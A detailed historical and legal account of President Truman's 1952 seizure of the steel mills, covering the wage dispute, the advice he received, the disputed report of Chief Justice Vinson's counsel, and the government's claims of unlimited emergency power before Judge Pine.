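# The Truman administration's legal arguments for seizing the steel mills in 1952

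## The 1952 steel dispute and the order to seize the mills

On 8 April 1952 President Harry S. Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. A national steel strike was due to begin within hours. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman believed that a halt in steel production would endanger them. No statute authorised the seizure. The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the government in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which is still the leading American case on the limits of presidential power.

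A seizure here means that the government takes possession of a private business and directs its operation while the owner keeps title. During the eight weeks of the steel seizure, the government's lawyers gave more than one legal justification for it. In the trial court, they claimed that the President had an emergency power with almost no limits. In the Supreme Court, they argued more cautiously that several of his constitutional powers were enough when taken together. Both arguments failed, so a president who wanted to seize another private business in an emergency without going to Congress would need a stronger one. One business a president might now consider seizing is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

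### The wage dispute

The Korean War began in June 1950, and Truman proclaimed a national emergency that December, although Congress never declared war. To stop military spending from driving up prices, the government controlled wages and prices. The Office of Price Stabilization ruled on prices, and the Wage Stabilization Board, whose members came from unions, industry and the public, handled wages. *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952* (Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953) explains that Truman had also given the Board the job of investigating labour disputes that threatened national defence. The Board could recommend terms in such a dispute, but it could impose them only if both sides had agreed beforehand to accept its decision.

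A steel settlement was difficult because the Board could propose a wage increase but had no say over the price of steel, and the companies did not want to grant the increase until they knew what they could charge.

On 1 November 1951 the United Steelworkers of America gave notice that it would end its contracts with the companies on 31 December and wanted new ones. U.S. Steel, the largest producer, later gave the court a day-by-day account, the *Chronology of Labor Dispute Between the United States Steel Company* and the union. Bargaining opened on 27 November with 22 union demands. By 10 December these had grown into what the union's lawyer called "literally 100 contract proposals". The two sides made little progress, and the union announced a strike for the end of the year. Federal mediators failed to prevent it, and on 22 December Truman referred the dispute to the Board. In a statement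 that day (Truman Library, 1951), he said that the Board would look for fair terms and that the Office of Price Stabilization would consider whether any price increase should follow. He asked both sides to keep the mills running in the meantime. They did, and the union postponed its strike several times, for a total of 99 days.

In its report of 20 March 1952, the Board recommended a raise of 12.5 cents an hour, backdated to 1 January, with a further 2.5 cents in July and another 2.5 cents in January 1953. Production workers in American manufacturing then earned an average of $1.64 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1952). The Board also recommended fringe benefits such as paid holidays and extra pay for Sunday work, at an estimated cost of 5.1 cents an hour in 1952 and 3.2 cents in 1953, and a union shop, which requires every employee to join the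 union. The Board's industry members dissented from most of these recommendations.

The union accepted the recommendations, but the companies rejected them. The companies objected to the union shop and said that wage increases this large would require a substantial rise in the price of steel. Price officials would allow only the increase of $2 to $3 a ton that the Capehart amendment to the price-control law required.

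The administration and the steel companies disagreed about how large a price increase the companies needed. In a broadcast published by the Truman Library (1952), Truman said that the companies were holding out for $12 a ton when the Board's terms would cost them only $4 or $5. He said they were already making a profit of about $19.50 a ton. John A. Stephens, a vice president of U.S. Steel, swore in an affidavit that the terms would raise his company's costs by about $12 a ton. Pay and benefits accounted for roughly $6 of that. The other $6 was a forecast based on Stephens's claim that the prices U.S. Steel paid its suppliers had risen in step with its wages in the past. That forecast accounts for most of the gap between Truman's figure and the company's. The administration was also divided on the issue. Charles E. Wilson, the Director of Defense Mobilization, thought the companies should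 have a substantial price increase, and he resigned at the end of March.

Bargaining resumed on 3 April. The companies offered 9 cents an hour and slightly more than 5 cents in fringe benefits, but not the union shop, and the union held out for everything the Board had recommended. On 4 April the union gave notice of a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. The companies began to cool their furnaces.

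### What the seizure changed

Truman announced the seizure by radio and television at 10:30 on the evening of 8 April. In Executive Order 10340, he directed Sawyer to take possession of the properties of about 85 companies it listed, including subsidiaries, and to operate them. Truman began the order with his reasons: the emergency he had proclaimed in 1950, the fighting in Korea, and the need for steel in weapons, the atomic energy programme and the wider economy. Sawyer carried it out through his own Order No. 1, which took effect at midnight.

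The seizure changed little in the mills. In a telegram preserved in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952), Sawyer appointed each company's president "Operating Manager for the United States" of his own company and told him to continue production and sales as before. The operating managers were to fly the American flag over the premises, post notices that the government had taken possession, and keep separate books for the period of government operation. Officers and employees stayed in their jobs. The companies continued to collect and spend money in their own names, and they could still pay dividends and interest. Sawyer excluded coal and metal mines and most company railroads from the seizure.

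Benjamin Fairless, the president of U.S. Steel, took up his appointment "under protest". He told Sawyer that the company considered the seizure unconstitutional and would go to court. The union called off the strike, and steel production continued.

The main danger to the companies was the third paragraph of the executive order, which directed Sawyer to "determine and prescribe terms and conditions of employment" in the mills. Sawyer could therefore grant the workers the wage increase that the companies had refused, at the companies' expense. He held back during another round of talks sponsored by the White House. When those failed on 15 April, he said that he would begin to consider new terms, and on 20 April he told a television audience that there would "certainly be some wage increases granted". Stephens estimated that the added employment costs for U.S. Steel alone would exceed $100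 million a year. He also argued that no company could reverse such an increase once the government gave up control of the mills.

Truman presented the seizure as a stopgap. In a message to Congress on 9 April (Truman Library, 1952), he called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and said he would cooperate on any legislation Congress wished to consider. Congress did not pass legislation to approve or end the seizure.

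### Where the power could come from

Truman based the order on his authority under "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and on his position as President and Commander in Chief. As Herlihy and colleagues point out, he cited no specific statute. His lawyers therefore had to explain which part of the Constitution, or which laws, he meant.

A president has statutory power when Congress grants it in an act. Express constitutional power comes from the words of the Constitution, as the power to grant pardons does. Inherent power, a more contested idea, is said to belong to the President by virtue of the office, without a statute or an express constitutional grant. The distinction mattered in 1952 because Congress can amend or repeal a statute, and a court can check whether the President has met its conditions. It is much harder to determine the limits of an inherent power and who may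 enforce them.

Nowhere in the Constitution is there an express power for the President to seize a business. The government's lawyers had to work from more general language in Article II, the part of the Constitution that deals with the presidency. In their *Brief for Petitioner*, filed in the Supreme Court in May, they relied above all on these clauses:

- **The Vesting Clause.** "The executive Power shall be vested in a President". On a broad reading, these words grant a general stock of executive power. On a narrow one, they only name the person who holds the powers that the rest of Article II goes on to list.
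- **The Take Care Clause.** The President "shall take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". This is a duty, and some power must come with it. Lawyers disagree about whether a president may rely on it to protect the general aims of a body of laws, such as the defence statutes, by a method that Congress did not provide.
- **The Commander-in-Chief Clause.** The President "shall be Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy". Few people doubt that this covers orders to troops in the field. Whether it reaches the factories at home that supply those troops is another matter.

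The Fifth Amendment also applies to any seizure, since it forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. It does not settle whether the President may order the taking without authorization from Congress.

Three statutes then in force dealt with strikes or with the taking of property:

- Under the Taft-Hartley Act, formally the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, the government could ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for up to 80 days, once a board of inquiry had reported on the dispute.
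- Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the President could seize a plant whose owner failed to fill a compulsory defence order.
- Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President could requisition or condemn property needed for national defence, with compensation to the owner.

Truman used none of them, a choice that his lawyers later had to defend before the Supreme Court.

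### What the companies asked the courts to do

The companies that went to court in Washington made about 70 per cent of the nation's steel, according to their lawyers. They sued Sawyer, who had carried out the seizure, rather than Truman. They asked for a declaratory judgment that the seizure was unlawful and for injunctions ordering Sawyer to stop.

Most of the court arguments in April were over provisional injunctions, which a court can issue before it finally decides a case. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that keeps matters as they are until the court can hold a fuller hearing. A preliminary injunction forbids or requires conduct until the court finally decides the case. A permanent injunction comes only with that final decision.

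A preliminary injunction is an exceptional remedy because the judge grants it before a full trial. In their written opposition to the companies' motions, the government's lawyers pointed out that a party seeking one must show it would otherwise suffer irreparable damage, meaning damage that a later award of money could not adequately remedy. The judge also balances the equities, weighing the harm an injunction would prevent against the harm it would cause, including harm to the public.

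These rules gave the government a way to keep the mills without winning the constitutional argument. A judge could refuse the injunction without ruling on the President's powers if the companies could sue for compensation afterwards, or if a strike would hurt the country more than the seizure hurt the companies. The government's lawyers made this argument at every stage, but they also asserted in the same opposition that the President had "inherent power" to take the mills and that the courts could not stop him by injunction.

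The case passed through the courts as follows. A stay is an order that suspends another order.

- **8 April.** On the night of the seizure, company lawyers ask Judge Bastian of the federal district court in Washington for temporary restraining orders. He declines to act until the government has had notice.
- **9 April.** Judge Holtzoff hears both sides and denies the restraining orders.
- **24 and 25 April.** Judge Pine hears the companies' motions for preliminary injunctions.
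- **29 April.** Pine announces that he will grant the injunctions. The union goes on strike.
- **30 April.** Pine signs the orders and refuses to stay them. The Court of Appeals grants a stay the same day, and Sawyer keeps the mills.
- **2 May.** The government asks the Supreme Court to take the case before the Court of Appeals has decided it. The union ends its strike at Truman's request.
- **3 May.** The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case. It extends the stay but forbids Sawyer to change wages or other terms of employment unless the companies and the union both consent.
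- **12 and 13 May.** The Supreme Court hears oral argument.
- **2 June.** The Supreme Court upholds Pine's injunction. The government gives up the mills, and the strike resumes.

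## The legal advice Truman received before the seizure

Truman's advisers all warned him that a steel strike would endanger national security, but they were much less certain that he had the legal authority to prevent one by seizing the mills. The evidence of their advice is uneven and includes a letter from a former Attorney General, a staff lawyer's warning, aides' recollections from decades later, and a disputed report that the Chief Justice privately approved the plan.

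### The options on Truman's desk

Truman had used the War Labor Disputes Act to seize the soft-coal mines during a strike in 1946, but that wartime statute had since expired. *The Chief Justice, the President, and the Politics*, a chapter of St. Clair and Gugin's biography of Chief Justice Fred M. Vinson, describes a long debate in 1952 over what Truman could do instead.

One possibility was an injunction against the union under the Taft-Hartley Act. Truman had vetoed the Act in 1947, Congress had passed it over his veto, and the unions detested it. His advisers also raised the practical objections that an injunction would last only 80 days and would force the steelworkers to keep working for wages they thought too low, although it was the companies that had rejected the Board's terms. Harold Enarson, a White House labour specialist who had helped to draft the veto message, defended this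 reasoning in the *Harold L. Enarson Oral History Interview* (Geselbracht, Sowell and colleagues, 1997). He said that seizure was the only method that had ever stopped a national emergency strike. He was speaking in 1996, however, and admitted that he was vague on the details of the Act.

Truman's advisers thought that the Selective Service Act and the Defense Production Act were too complicated, too slow or might not apply. According to Korman's primer on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Truman could have asked Congress for new authority but believed that it would not act in time. He could also have let the companies charge more for steel, but he feared that other industries would then demand the same treatment and that price controls would collapse.

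A seizure on the President's own authority would keep the mills running, leave price controls intact, and give the government leverage in bargaining. Korman, drawing on Maeva Marcus's history *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (1977), explains that Truman hoped the companies would settle quickly once they faced a government-imposed wage increase. A quick settlement could end the seizure before the Supreme Court had to rule on it.

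The union and the steel companies nearly reached a settlement at the White House on 3 May. David Feller, a lawyer for the union, writes in *Thoughts about the Steel Seizure Case* (2003) that the union's general counsel, Arthur Goldberg, told him to start drafting the terms. The talks stopped when the negotiators heard that the Supreme Court had barred Sawyer from changing wages on his own, which left the companies with little to fear from waiting.

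### Clark's letter and the Justice Department

The main official support for inherent presidential power was a letter that Tom Clark had written as Attorney General in 1949, when the Senate labour committee was considering repealing the Taft-Hartley Act. Clark wrote that the President's inherent power to deal with emergencies affecting the health, safety and welfare of the whole nation was "exceedingly great". St. Clair and Gugin, who misdate the letter to 1947, say that it gave Truman good reason to expect the courts to uphold him. Korman says that much of the government's legal position came from the letter.

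The letter was weak support for seizing the steel mills. Clark relied on the 1946 coal dispute, in which the government had won a court order against the miners' union. But Truman had seized the coal mines under a statute, so the courts had not needed to decide whether he could have seized them without one. Clark's sentence was also about emergencies in general, and he did not mention taking private property.

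In the *Tom C. Clark Oral History Interview* (1977), recorded in 1973, Clark said he had declined to answer the committee's question because an Attorney General gives legal opinions only to the President. He had then added a postscript about the extent of the President's inherent powers. "I shouldn't have done it," he said. He was recalling the wording after more than twenty years, and he had a reason to play down what he had written, since he had voted against Truman in the steel case.

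By April 1952 Clark was on the Supreme Court and the Justice Department had no Attorney General. J. Howard McGrath had left the post on 3 April after a quarrel over a corruption inquiry. Truman nominated James P. McGranery the same day, but McGranery did not take office until 27 May, according to a note in the Truman Library's transcript of a news conference. In the meantime Philip Perlman, the Solicitor General, ran the department. His usual job was to argue the government's cases in the Supreme Court.

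Perlman may have advised Truman in person that the seizure was lawful, but neither Korman nor St. Clair and Gugin mention such advice in their accounts of the decision. The Justice Department's position is much easier to establish after 8 April, when its lawyers defended the seizure in court as an exercise of inherent power.

### The White House staff and the Cabinet

At least one White House lawyer, Milton Kayle, had doubts about the seizure's legality. He worked for Charles Murphy, the President's counsel, and David Stowe, the assistant who handled labour matters. On 1 April, a week before the seizure, Kayle sent Stowe a memorandum on what he later called its "questionable legal basis". In *A View from the Inside*, Kayle (2003) took this as proof that Truman knew he might lose in the Supreme Court. The memorandum is evidence only that Stowe knew of the risk, although he attended the President's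 morning staff meetings and could easily have passed the warning on.

Kayle and his colleagues still thought the seizure would probably survive a lawsuit. They expected the companies to ask for an injunction and the judge to refuse it by balancing the equities, without ruling on the President's powers. Truman and his senior staff believed they would win if the case reached the Supreme Court. Enarson maintained that nobody could have predicted the Court's decision. Kayle's warning makes that hard to accept, and Enarson acknowledged that he had taken no direct part in the discussions that led to the seizure.

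Truman himself probably needed little persuading. Hechler (2003), another of his aides, writes in *Presidential Power and Truman's Seizure of the Steel Mills* that Truman took encouragement from Theodore Roosevelt's theory of the presidency. Roosevelt had held that a president could do anything that the Constitution, or Congress under its constitutional powers, did not specifically prohibit. In 1951 Truman had insisted that he could send troops to Europe without congressional approval. He got his way, and no court ever tested his authority.

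The best-documented advice from the Cabinet concerned the need for steel. Truman recalled in his memoirs that Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, warned him that even a short stoppage would increase the military risk, and told him that the army in Korea was holding its line with ammunition and not with soldiers' lives. Enarson attended a meeting where Pentagon officials detailed their steel and aluminium needs, and he left convinced that they would regard any interruption as intolerable. Korman adds that some kinds of ammunition were already scarce and that a steel shortage threatened the production of atomic weapons. These were strong reasons to prevent a strike, but they did not show that the President could lawfully seize the mills, or that he had to do so before trying an injunction that might have kept them open for another 80 days.

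Feller heard from Goldberg that Sawyer, who had to run the mills, was reluctant to put any of the Wage Stabilization Board's recommendations into effect. This account is second-hand and concerns the weeks after the seizure, so it is weak evidence of what Sawyer told Truman beforehand or what he thought of the President's legal authority.

### The report that Chief Justice Vinson approved the seizure

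The journalist Robert J. Donovan reported in *Tumultuous Years* (1982) that Chief Justice Fred Vinson had privately advised Truman to go ahead with the seizure and had given him legal grounds for it. In Donovan's account, when Treasury Secretary John Snyder argued strongly against the seizure, Truman replied that Vinson had assured him it would be constitutional.

The story clearly pointed to Snyder as the source, but Donovan refused to confirm this to reporters. According to St. Clair and Gugin, the historian Robert Ferrell later wrote that after Snyder's death, Donovan had acknowledged him as the source. In 1986 the President's daughter, Margaret Truman, made a similar claim in a book about her mother. She added that Vinson had told her father the Supreme Court would uphold him. Korman presents the advice as fact, citing David McCullough's biography *Truman* (1992).

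There is less evidence for Vinson's advice than the number of books reporting it suggests. Snyder repeated what Truman had told him and did not claim to have heard Vinson give the advice. His story appeared in print thirty years after the seizure, when Truman and Vinson were both dead. Margaret Truman could have heard it separately from her parents, but she published her account after Donovan's.

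Ferrell doubted the story. He pointed out that Truman had studied law for two years and knew that he could not properly receive information about the case from the Chief Justice. Snyder was also a questionable witness, because he and Vinson disliked each other and Vinson had tried to keep him out of posts in the administration. Truman wrote a detailed account of the steel dispute but never mentioned consulting Snyder about seizing the plants.

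On the other hand, Truman and Vinson were close enough for such a conversation to be plausible. Truman had urged Vinson to run for president in 1952. On 18 and 25 February, about six weeks before the seizure, Vinson attended private meetings on whether Truman should seek another term. Vinson had also been indiscreet before. While the Supreme Court was considering the coal case, he reportedly told Justice Frank Murphy, "We've got to help the administration out of this mess." The columnist Drew Pearson broadcast that Vinson had told Truman how the Court would rule in that case, but Pearson corrected the report a week later.

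Two of Vinson's law clerks, Newton Minow and Howard Trienens, suspected that he had advised Truman on the steel seizure. The Court's opinion in that case was the only thing they had ever seen upset him. But Trienens also offered a simpler explanation for Vinson's strong feelings. Vinson "had been the seizor" as a wartime economic official, and Trienens thought he would have supported the power to seize whoever was president.

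Historians have not settled whether Vinson advised Truman before the seizure. Donovan accepted that he did and called his conduct "most questionable". St. Clair and Gugin say only that Vinson's advice may have influenced Truman, and they found no direct evidence to corroborate it. Marcus wrote her history without Donovan's evidence, since his book came out five years after hers. Even if the conversation took place, it is unclear whether Vinson gave his own opinion that the seizure was lawful or predicted that the Court would uphold it. It is also not known whether Truman would have acted differently without Vinson's assurance.

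If Vinson did advise Truman, he acted improperly. A judge should hear both sides before reaching a view, and the steel companies could not answer arguments made in a private conversation. A judge who has assured a president that an action is lawful also has a personal stake in defending that assurance. The justices had declined to give presidents legal advice since 1793, when they turned down a request from George Washington.

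Some justices had continued to counsel presidents informally. Bruce Murphy, who studied the practice, called Vinson's reported advice arguably unwise but said no ethical standard governed it. Clark Clifford, a former counsel to Truman, at first saw nothing wrong with Vinson being Truman's confidant. He later changed his mind because such discussions involve a justice, "at least subconsciously", in the president's political fate.

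### Why the seizure looked safer than it was

Vinson's assurance would also have been a poor guide to the outcome, because he had only one of nine votes. Truman had some reason to be hopeful about the other justices. He or Franklin Roosevelt had appointed every member of the Court, and eight of the nine were Democrats. Harold Burton and Sherman Minton had sat on either side of him in the Senate, and Minton's former clerk Abner Mikva recalled in *Supreme Court Law Clerks' Recollections of October Term 1951* (2008) that Truman used to call them his two lawyers. As Attorney General, Robert Jackson had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant, and Clark had written the 1949 letter.

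But Burton, Jackson and Clark voted against Truman, and the U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case lists only Minton and Stanley Reed as joining Vinson's dissent. Even the justices misjudged one another. Before they met to vote, Clark had told Vinson, "If you have four, I'll be the fifth." About a week before the oral argument, Burton left a lunch with five colleagues believing he was almost alone in opposing the seizure. Clark later told Hess that what people say before they join the Court has little bearing on how they vote as justices.

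The history of earlier seizures also misled Truman's advisers into treating the legality of seizing a business without a statute as settled in their favour, when it was still an open question. No ruling against a president's seizure of a business had survived an appeal, and owners who sued had usually asked for money afterwards rather than the return of their plants. But the Supreme Court had never approved a seizure made without a statute. When Roosevelt's government seized the mail-order company Montgomery Ward in 1944, an appeals court upheld the action, but the government gave up control before the Supreme Court could rule.

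They also had reason to think the companies might not pursue a lawsuit to the end, because winning would bring back the strike. Feller recalled that one smaller producer, Colorado Fuel and Iron, stayed out of the litigation for this reason. Its lawyer, Howard Holtzman, did not want to tell the board that the company had won in court but its workers had walked out. The larger producers sued anyway, because they wanted a court to stop Sawyer before he raised wages.

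## 24 and 25 April: the claim of unlimited emergency power before Judge Pine

The companies' motions for preliminary injunctions came before Judge David Pine on Thursday 24 April. Holmes Baldridge, the Assistant Attorney General who headed the Justice Department's Civil Division, defended the seizure. Although he called a different argument his main one, he told Pine over two days that the President had taken the mills without relying on any statute, that the President's power was unlimited in a great enough emergency, and that no court could decide whether the emergency was real.

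### How the President's power became the issue

Baldridge mainly argued that a strike would do more harm than the seizure, so Pine should refuse the injunctions whatever he thought of the President's powers. He said he raised the President's immunity from suit only as an additional reason.

U.S. Steel's lawyer, Theodore Kiendl, asked only for an order forbidding Sawyer to change wages and other terms of employment before a full trial. Pine thought this illogical, because he would have to find the seizure probably illegal and then allow it to continue. Bruce Bromley, for Bethlehem Steel, said his client wanted "the whole hog", meaning the return of its mills, and most of the other companies' lawyers agreed.

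Pine then asked whether the government opposed even Kiendl's limited order. Baldridge said it did, because Sawyer was responsible for running the plants. If Baldridge had agreed to the order, Pine might have ended the hearing for U.S. Steel, although the other companies would have continued. Later that morning, Luther Day of Republic Steel left it to Pine whether to decide the legality of the seizure at this stage, and Pine asked how he could avoid deciding it.

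Baldridge also had less time to prepare because the government refused to freeze wages. The companies had delivered most of their briefs the night before the hearing or that morning, and he asked for a week to answer them. Pine would wait only if the government promised to leave wages unchanged in the meantime, which Baldridge had no authority to do. Kiendl showed little sympathy, reminding the court that when the companies had asked for an early trial two weeks earlier, Baldridge had objected to being rushed.

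### The first afternoon

Baldridge began at 3:12 and had about forty minutes. He spent much of that time on affidavits from Secretary of Defense Lovett and other officials about the need for steel. Shortly before the court adjourned, Pine asked him where the President's power came from.

Baldridge agreed that he was not asserting any statutory power. As Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* points out, Truman's order had invoked both the Constitution and the laws of the United States, so Baldridge was giving up one of the two sources of authority that the President had claimed. Pine asked whether he also disclaimed any express constitutional power. Baldridge replied that the government relied on the first three sections of Article II and "whatever inherent, implied or residual powers may flow therefrom".

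Baldridge argued that, in peace or war, the President had a duty to act when an emergency threatened the whole country and required immediate action that no statute provided for. Pine asked if that meant unlimited power in an emergency. Baldridge said at first that the President could take whatever action the emergency required. Pine asked again whether the power was unlimited if the emergency was great. "I suppose if you carry it to its logical conclusion, that is true," Baldridge answered. He added that the ballot box and impeachment were two limits on executive power. He also agreed that the President decided when there was an emergency and that the courts could not review the decision.

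Neither of his limits, elections and impeachment, would have helped the steel companies. Truman had announced in March that he would not run again, and an impeachment would not have reversed a wage increase. Randolph Childs, who represented a smaller company, E. J. Lavino & Co., warned that strong rulers elsewhere in the hemisphere had done away with both.

The word "unlimited" came from Pine's questions, and a lawyer with more time to prepare might have refused to accept it. But most of the substance was already in the memorandum that the government had filed before the hearing. *Brief for Armco Steel Corporation and Sheffield Steel Corporation* (Tuttle, Petigrue and colleagues) quotes it at length. In the memorandum, the government adopted Theodore Roosevelt's broad view of the presidency, which it called the "stewardship" theory and which had also encouraged Truman. It described the President's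 finding of an emergency as "not subject to judicial review" and called the idea of restraining him by injunction "somewhat startling". The subject was not new to government lawyers. The Truman Library's *Baldridge, Holmes Papers* include a file on inherent executive power in labour disputes dated February 1949, the year of Clark's letter to the Senate.

The memorandum was more careful than Baldridge's answers in one respect. In a footnote, the government denied that the President had any power from outside the Constitution and conceded that "his actions are subject to constitutional limitations". The only limitation it named for the steel case was the duty to pay just compensation. Baldridge might have sounded less extreme if he had begun with this concession, but it would have given Pine little to enforce. If a court may not question the emergency or restrain the President or anyone acting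 for him, the limits on his power depend on his willingness to observe them.

Childs gave Pine an example of what an unreviewable finding could mean. The government had seized Lavino's plants along with the steel mills, on the ground that bargaining had failed to settle a dispute between the company and the steelworkers. According to Childs, Lavino made furnace linings and ferromanganese rather than steel, had never bargained alongside the steel companies, and had not been told that it was part of the dispute. It first heard of a strike at its plants on 7 April. Baldridge admitted that the government had tried to cover everybody and that "undoubtedly there were some companies that were not having wage difficulties", but said it had since released several of them. It had kept Lavino's plants because Sawyer believed that strikes would follow if he returned them.

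A mistake about one company does not mean that there was no national emergency. But under Baldridge's theory, a court could not have corrected a mistake about the company or about the emergency. When Childs said that the President could not manufacture a controversy where none existed, Pine reminded him that the government claimed unlimited powers for the President, and the courtroom laughed.

### Executive power without a list

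Baldridge based his theory on a difference in wording between two articles of the Constitution. Article I gives Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted" and then lists them. The Vesting Clause of Article II omits the words "herein granted". Baldridge concluded that Congress had only the powers on its list, plus whatever it needed to carry them out, while the President had all executive power, listed or not. He compared the President's power in an emergency to the right of self-defence.

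Pine asked Baldridge if he meant that the people had limited the powers of Congress and the courts when they adopted the Constitution, but not those of the President. "That is the way we read Article II of the Constitution," Baldridge said. Pine told him that he had never heard that view in any authoritative court opinion.

Alexander Hamilton had supported this reading, arguing that Article II names only the principal executive powers and that the rest come from the general grant. Baldridge also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court held that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote the opinion and described the grant of executive power in somewhat broad terms. Ten years earlier Taft had written that the President had "no undefined residuum of power" to use in the public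 interest, but Baldridge argued that Taft had changed his mind once he faced a real case.

Charles Tuttle, the lawyer for Armco Steel, had a good answer to the argument about wording. Article III, which creates the federal courts, also lacks the words "herein granted", yet Baldridge accepted that the courts' powers were limited. The absence of those words therefore could not by itself make a power unlimited. Baldridge might have replied that Article III lists the kinds of cases federal courts may hear, whereas Article II never defines executive power as a whole. But he would still have had to show that taking private property was an executive power. John Bane, for Jones & Laughlin Steel, argued that the power to seize property for military supply belonged to Congress, citing a Supreme Court decision from the Second World War.

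John Wilson, for Youngstown Sheet and Tube, asked why the Constitution would list particular powers, such as the command of the army and the power to pardon, if the opening words of Article II had already given the President everything. He read aloud a speech by Senator Daniel Webster, who had pointed out that executive power meant different things in different countries. Webster did not believe the framers of a limited government would have handed over something so ill-defined "in the lump".

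Wilson also claimed that the Supreme Court had repudiated Taft's broad language when it decided *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but this overstated the decision. The Court held that the President could not freely dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and it disapproved anything in *Myers* that was inconsistent with its decision. It did not settle whether Article II contains a general grant of power.

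Pine tried to find out whether Baldridge was claiming an inherent power or an implied one. An implied power is one that an official needs in order to use an express power, so the express power limits it, whereas an inherent power has no such limit. Congress has implied powers, and the companies' lawyers said that the President's were no different. Baldridge said that he did not want to get into "a discussion of semantics", but the distinction determined how much power he was claiming. By using the words interchangeably, he lost the chance to argue that the President's emergency power had limits.

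Baldridge also had the beginnings of a more limited argument. In *In re Neagle* (1890), which arose after a federal marshal killed a man while protecting a justice, the Supreme Court had held that the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out covers more than enforcing statutes. He pointed out that the United States had promised by treaty to supply weapons to its NATO allies and could not keep that promise without steel. On this view, Truman had seized the mills to carry out an existing legal obligation.

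Wilson replied that in *Neagle*, and in a similar case about a railway strike, the President had been protecting the operation of laws that Congress had passed, such as those on the courts and the mail. He did not address the treaty argument. That argument was narrower than the claim to all executive power, but Baldridge gave it only a few sentences.

Baldridge made even less use of the President's position as Commander in Chief, although American troops were fighting in Korea. He mentioned it as one source of the power but did not develop the argument. Kiendl had already remarked that the government's lawyers seemed to avoid the point. He said the Constitution made the President commander of the army and navy, not of "the economic resources of this country".

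### Sawyer as the President's "alter ego"

Baldridge also argued that Pine could not stop the seizure even if it was unlawful. He said that the President had seized the mills and that Sawyer, as his "alter ego", had merely taken care of the details. Since no court could issue an injunction against the President, he argued, none could issue one against Sawyer for carrying out his order.

On the second day he put this in more technical terms, arguing that the President was an indispensable party, meaning someone without whom the court could not properly decide the case. Because the companies could not make the President a defendant, he argued, their suits had to fail.

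He relied on *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867). Mississippi had asked the Supreme Court to stop President Andrew Johnson and one of his generals from enforcing the Reconstruction Acts, the laws under which the army governed the defeated South. The Court refused, saying of Congress and the President that "neither can be restrained in its action by the judicial department".

Mississippi v. Johnson supported the government less than Baldridge suggested. In the rest of the sentence he read to Pine, the Court said that courts may, in proper cases, judge the acts of Congress and the President once they have been performed, and Sawyer had already taken possession of the mills. Unlike President Johnson, Truman had no act of Congress to enforce. The steel companies had sued only Sawyer, and Tuttle added that the Court had decided only that it would not accept a suit naming the President as a defendant.

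Suits of that kind were common. Under cases including *United States v. Lee* (1882), a court could treat an official who exceeded his authority as a private wrongdoer and order him to return what he had taken. Bane told Pine that this made Sawyer an ordinary trespasser and that his being Secretary of Commerce was an "accident". Baldridge accepted the rule for officials who went beyond a statute or acted under an unconstitutional one, but said it did not apply to an official who relied directly on the President's constitutional powers. Pine asked whether acting without a statute put Sawyer on a "preferred plane", and Baldridge said that was correct. His argument had the odd result that a court could enjoin an official who misread an act of Congress but not one who relied on the President's powers without any statute.

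Kiendl cited *Williams v. Fanning* (1947) to show that the President did not have to be a party. In that case the Supreme Court had allowed a suit against a local postmaster without joining his superior in Washington, because an order against the postmaster would give the plaintiff everything it needed. The same was true of Sawyer, who held the mills and had the power to change wages. Baldridge objected that the President could appoint someone else to run the mills, or run them himself. Pine said he would cross that bridge when he came to it. Tuttle thought the objection made the government's position worse, since each new appointee would claim the same immunity.

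As further proof that Sawyer acted only for the President, Baldridge read out a letter in which Sawyer promised to send any proposed wage changes to Truman for approval. Sawyer had written it on 23 April, the day before the hearing, and Pine asked whether it was self-serving.

The government kept making the argument after the hearing. When Perlman asked the Court of Appeals for a stay, he said Pine's injunction was in essence an order against the President. Tuttle and colleagues quote Judge Edgerton's response: "I thought the injunction was against Mr. Sawyer." The chief judge took Perlman to mean that a court could not stop the seizure even if the court found it illegal, and said, "We have never been told that before."

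### The execution and the house

Pine tested the claim of immunity with two imaginary cases. On the first afternoon, he asked whether a court could intervene if the President told Sawyer to take Baldridge into custody and have him executed in the morning. Baldridge said he would have a remedy if a statute protected him, but he could not think of one. Pine reminded him of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and gave him the night to consider his answer.

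Baldridge replied by citing *Ex parte Merryman*, a case from the first months of the Civil War. Soldiers had taken a Maryland man named Merryman from his home and imprisoned him in Fort McHenry. He applied to Chief Justice Roger Taney for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that requires a jailer to justify a detention before a judge. Taney ruled that President Lincoln had no power to suspend the writ. The army still refused to release Merryman, and Taney had his opinion sent to Lincoln, leaving him to decide what to do. Baldridge took this to mean that a court had no power to restrain the President.

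Pine remembered the case differently. He said, correctly, that Taney had lacked the physical force to overcome the army but had never denied the court's legal authority to act. In a passage that Tuttle and colleagues reproduce, Taney wrote that he had used all his lawful power and that it had been "resisted by a force too strong for me to overcome". Tuttle told Pine that the case was a most unfortunate one for the government to cite, because Taney had also said that no emergency allowed a president to arrest a citizen except to assist the courts. *Merryman* shows that a president with an army can ignore a judge, but not that the judge has no right to rule against him.

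Pine then offered what he called a less difficult case, in which the President declared that the public interest required seizing Baldridge's home and sent an agent to take it and evict him. Pine asked whether a court could stop the agent. Baldridge replied, "I would rather, Your Honor, not answer a case in that extremity."

The question was hard for Baldridge because, with the house as with the steel mills, the President declared an emergency and sent an agent to take private property without a statute. Under Baldridge's theory, the owner could sue for compensation but could not get the house back, and he evidently did not want to say so. He said instead that a court should look at the circumstances in which the President used his power, and that no president would use it without a grave emergency.

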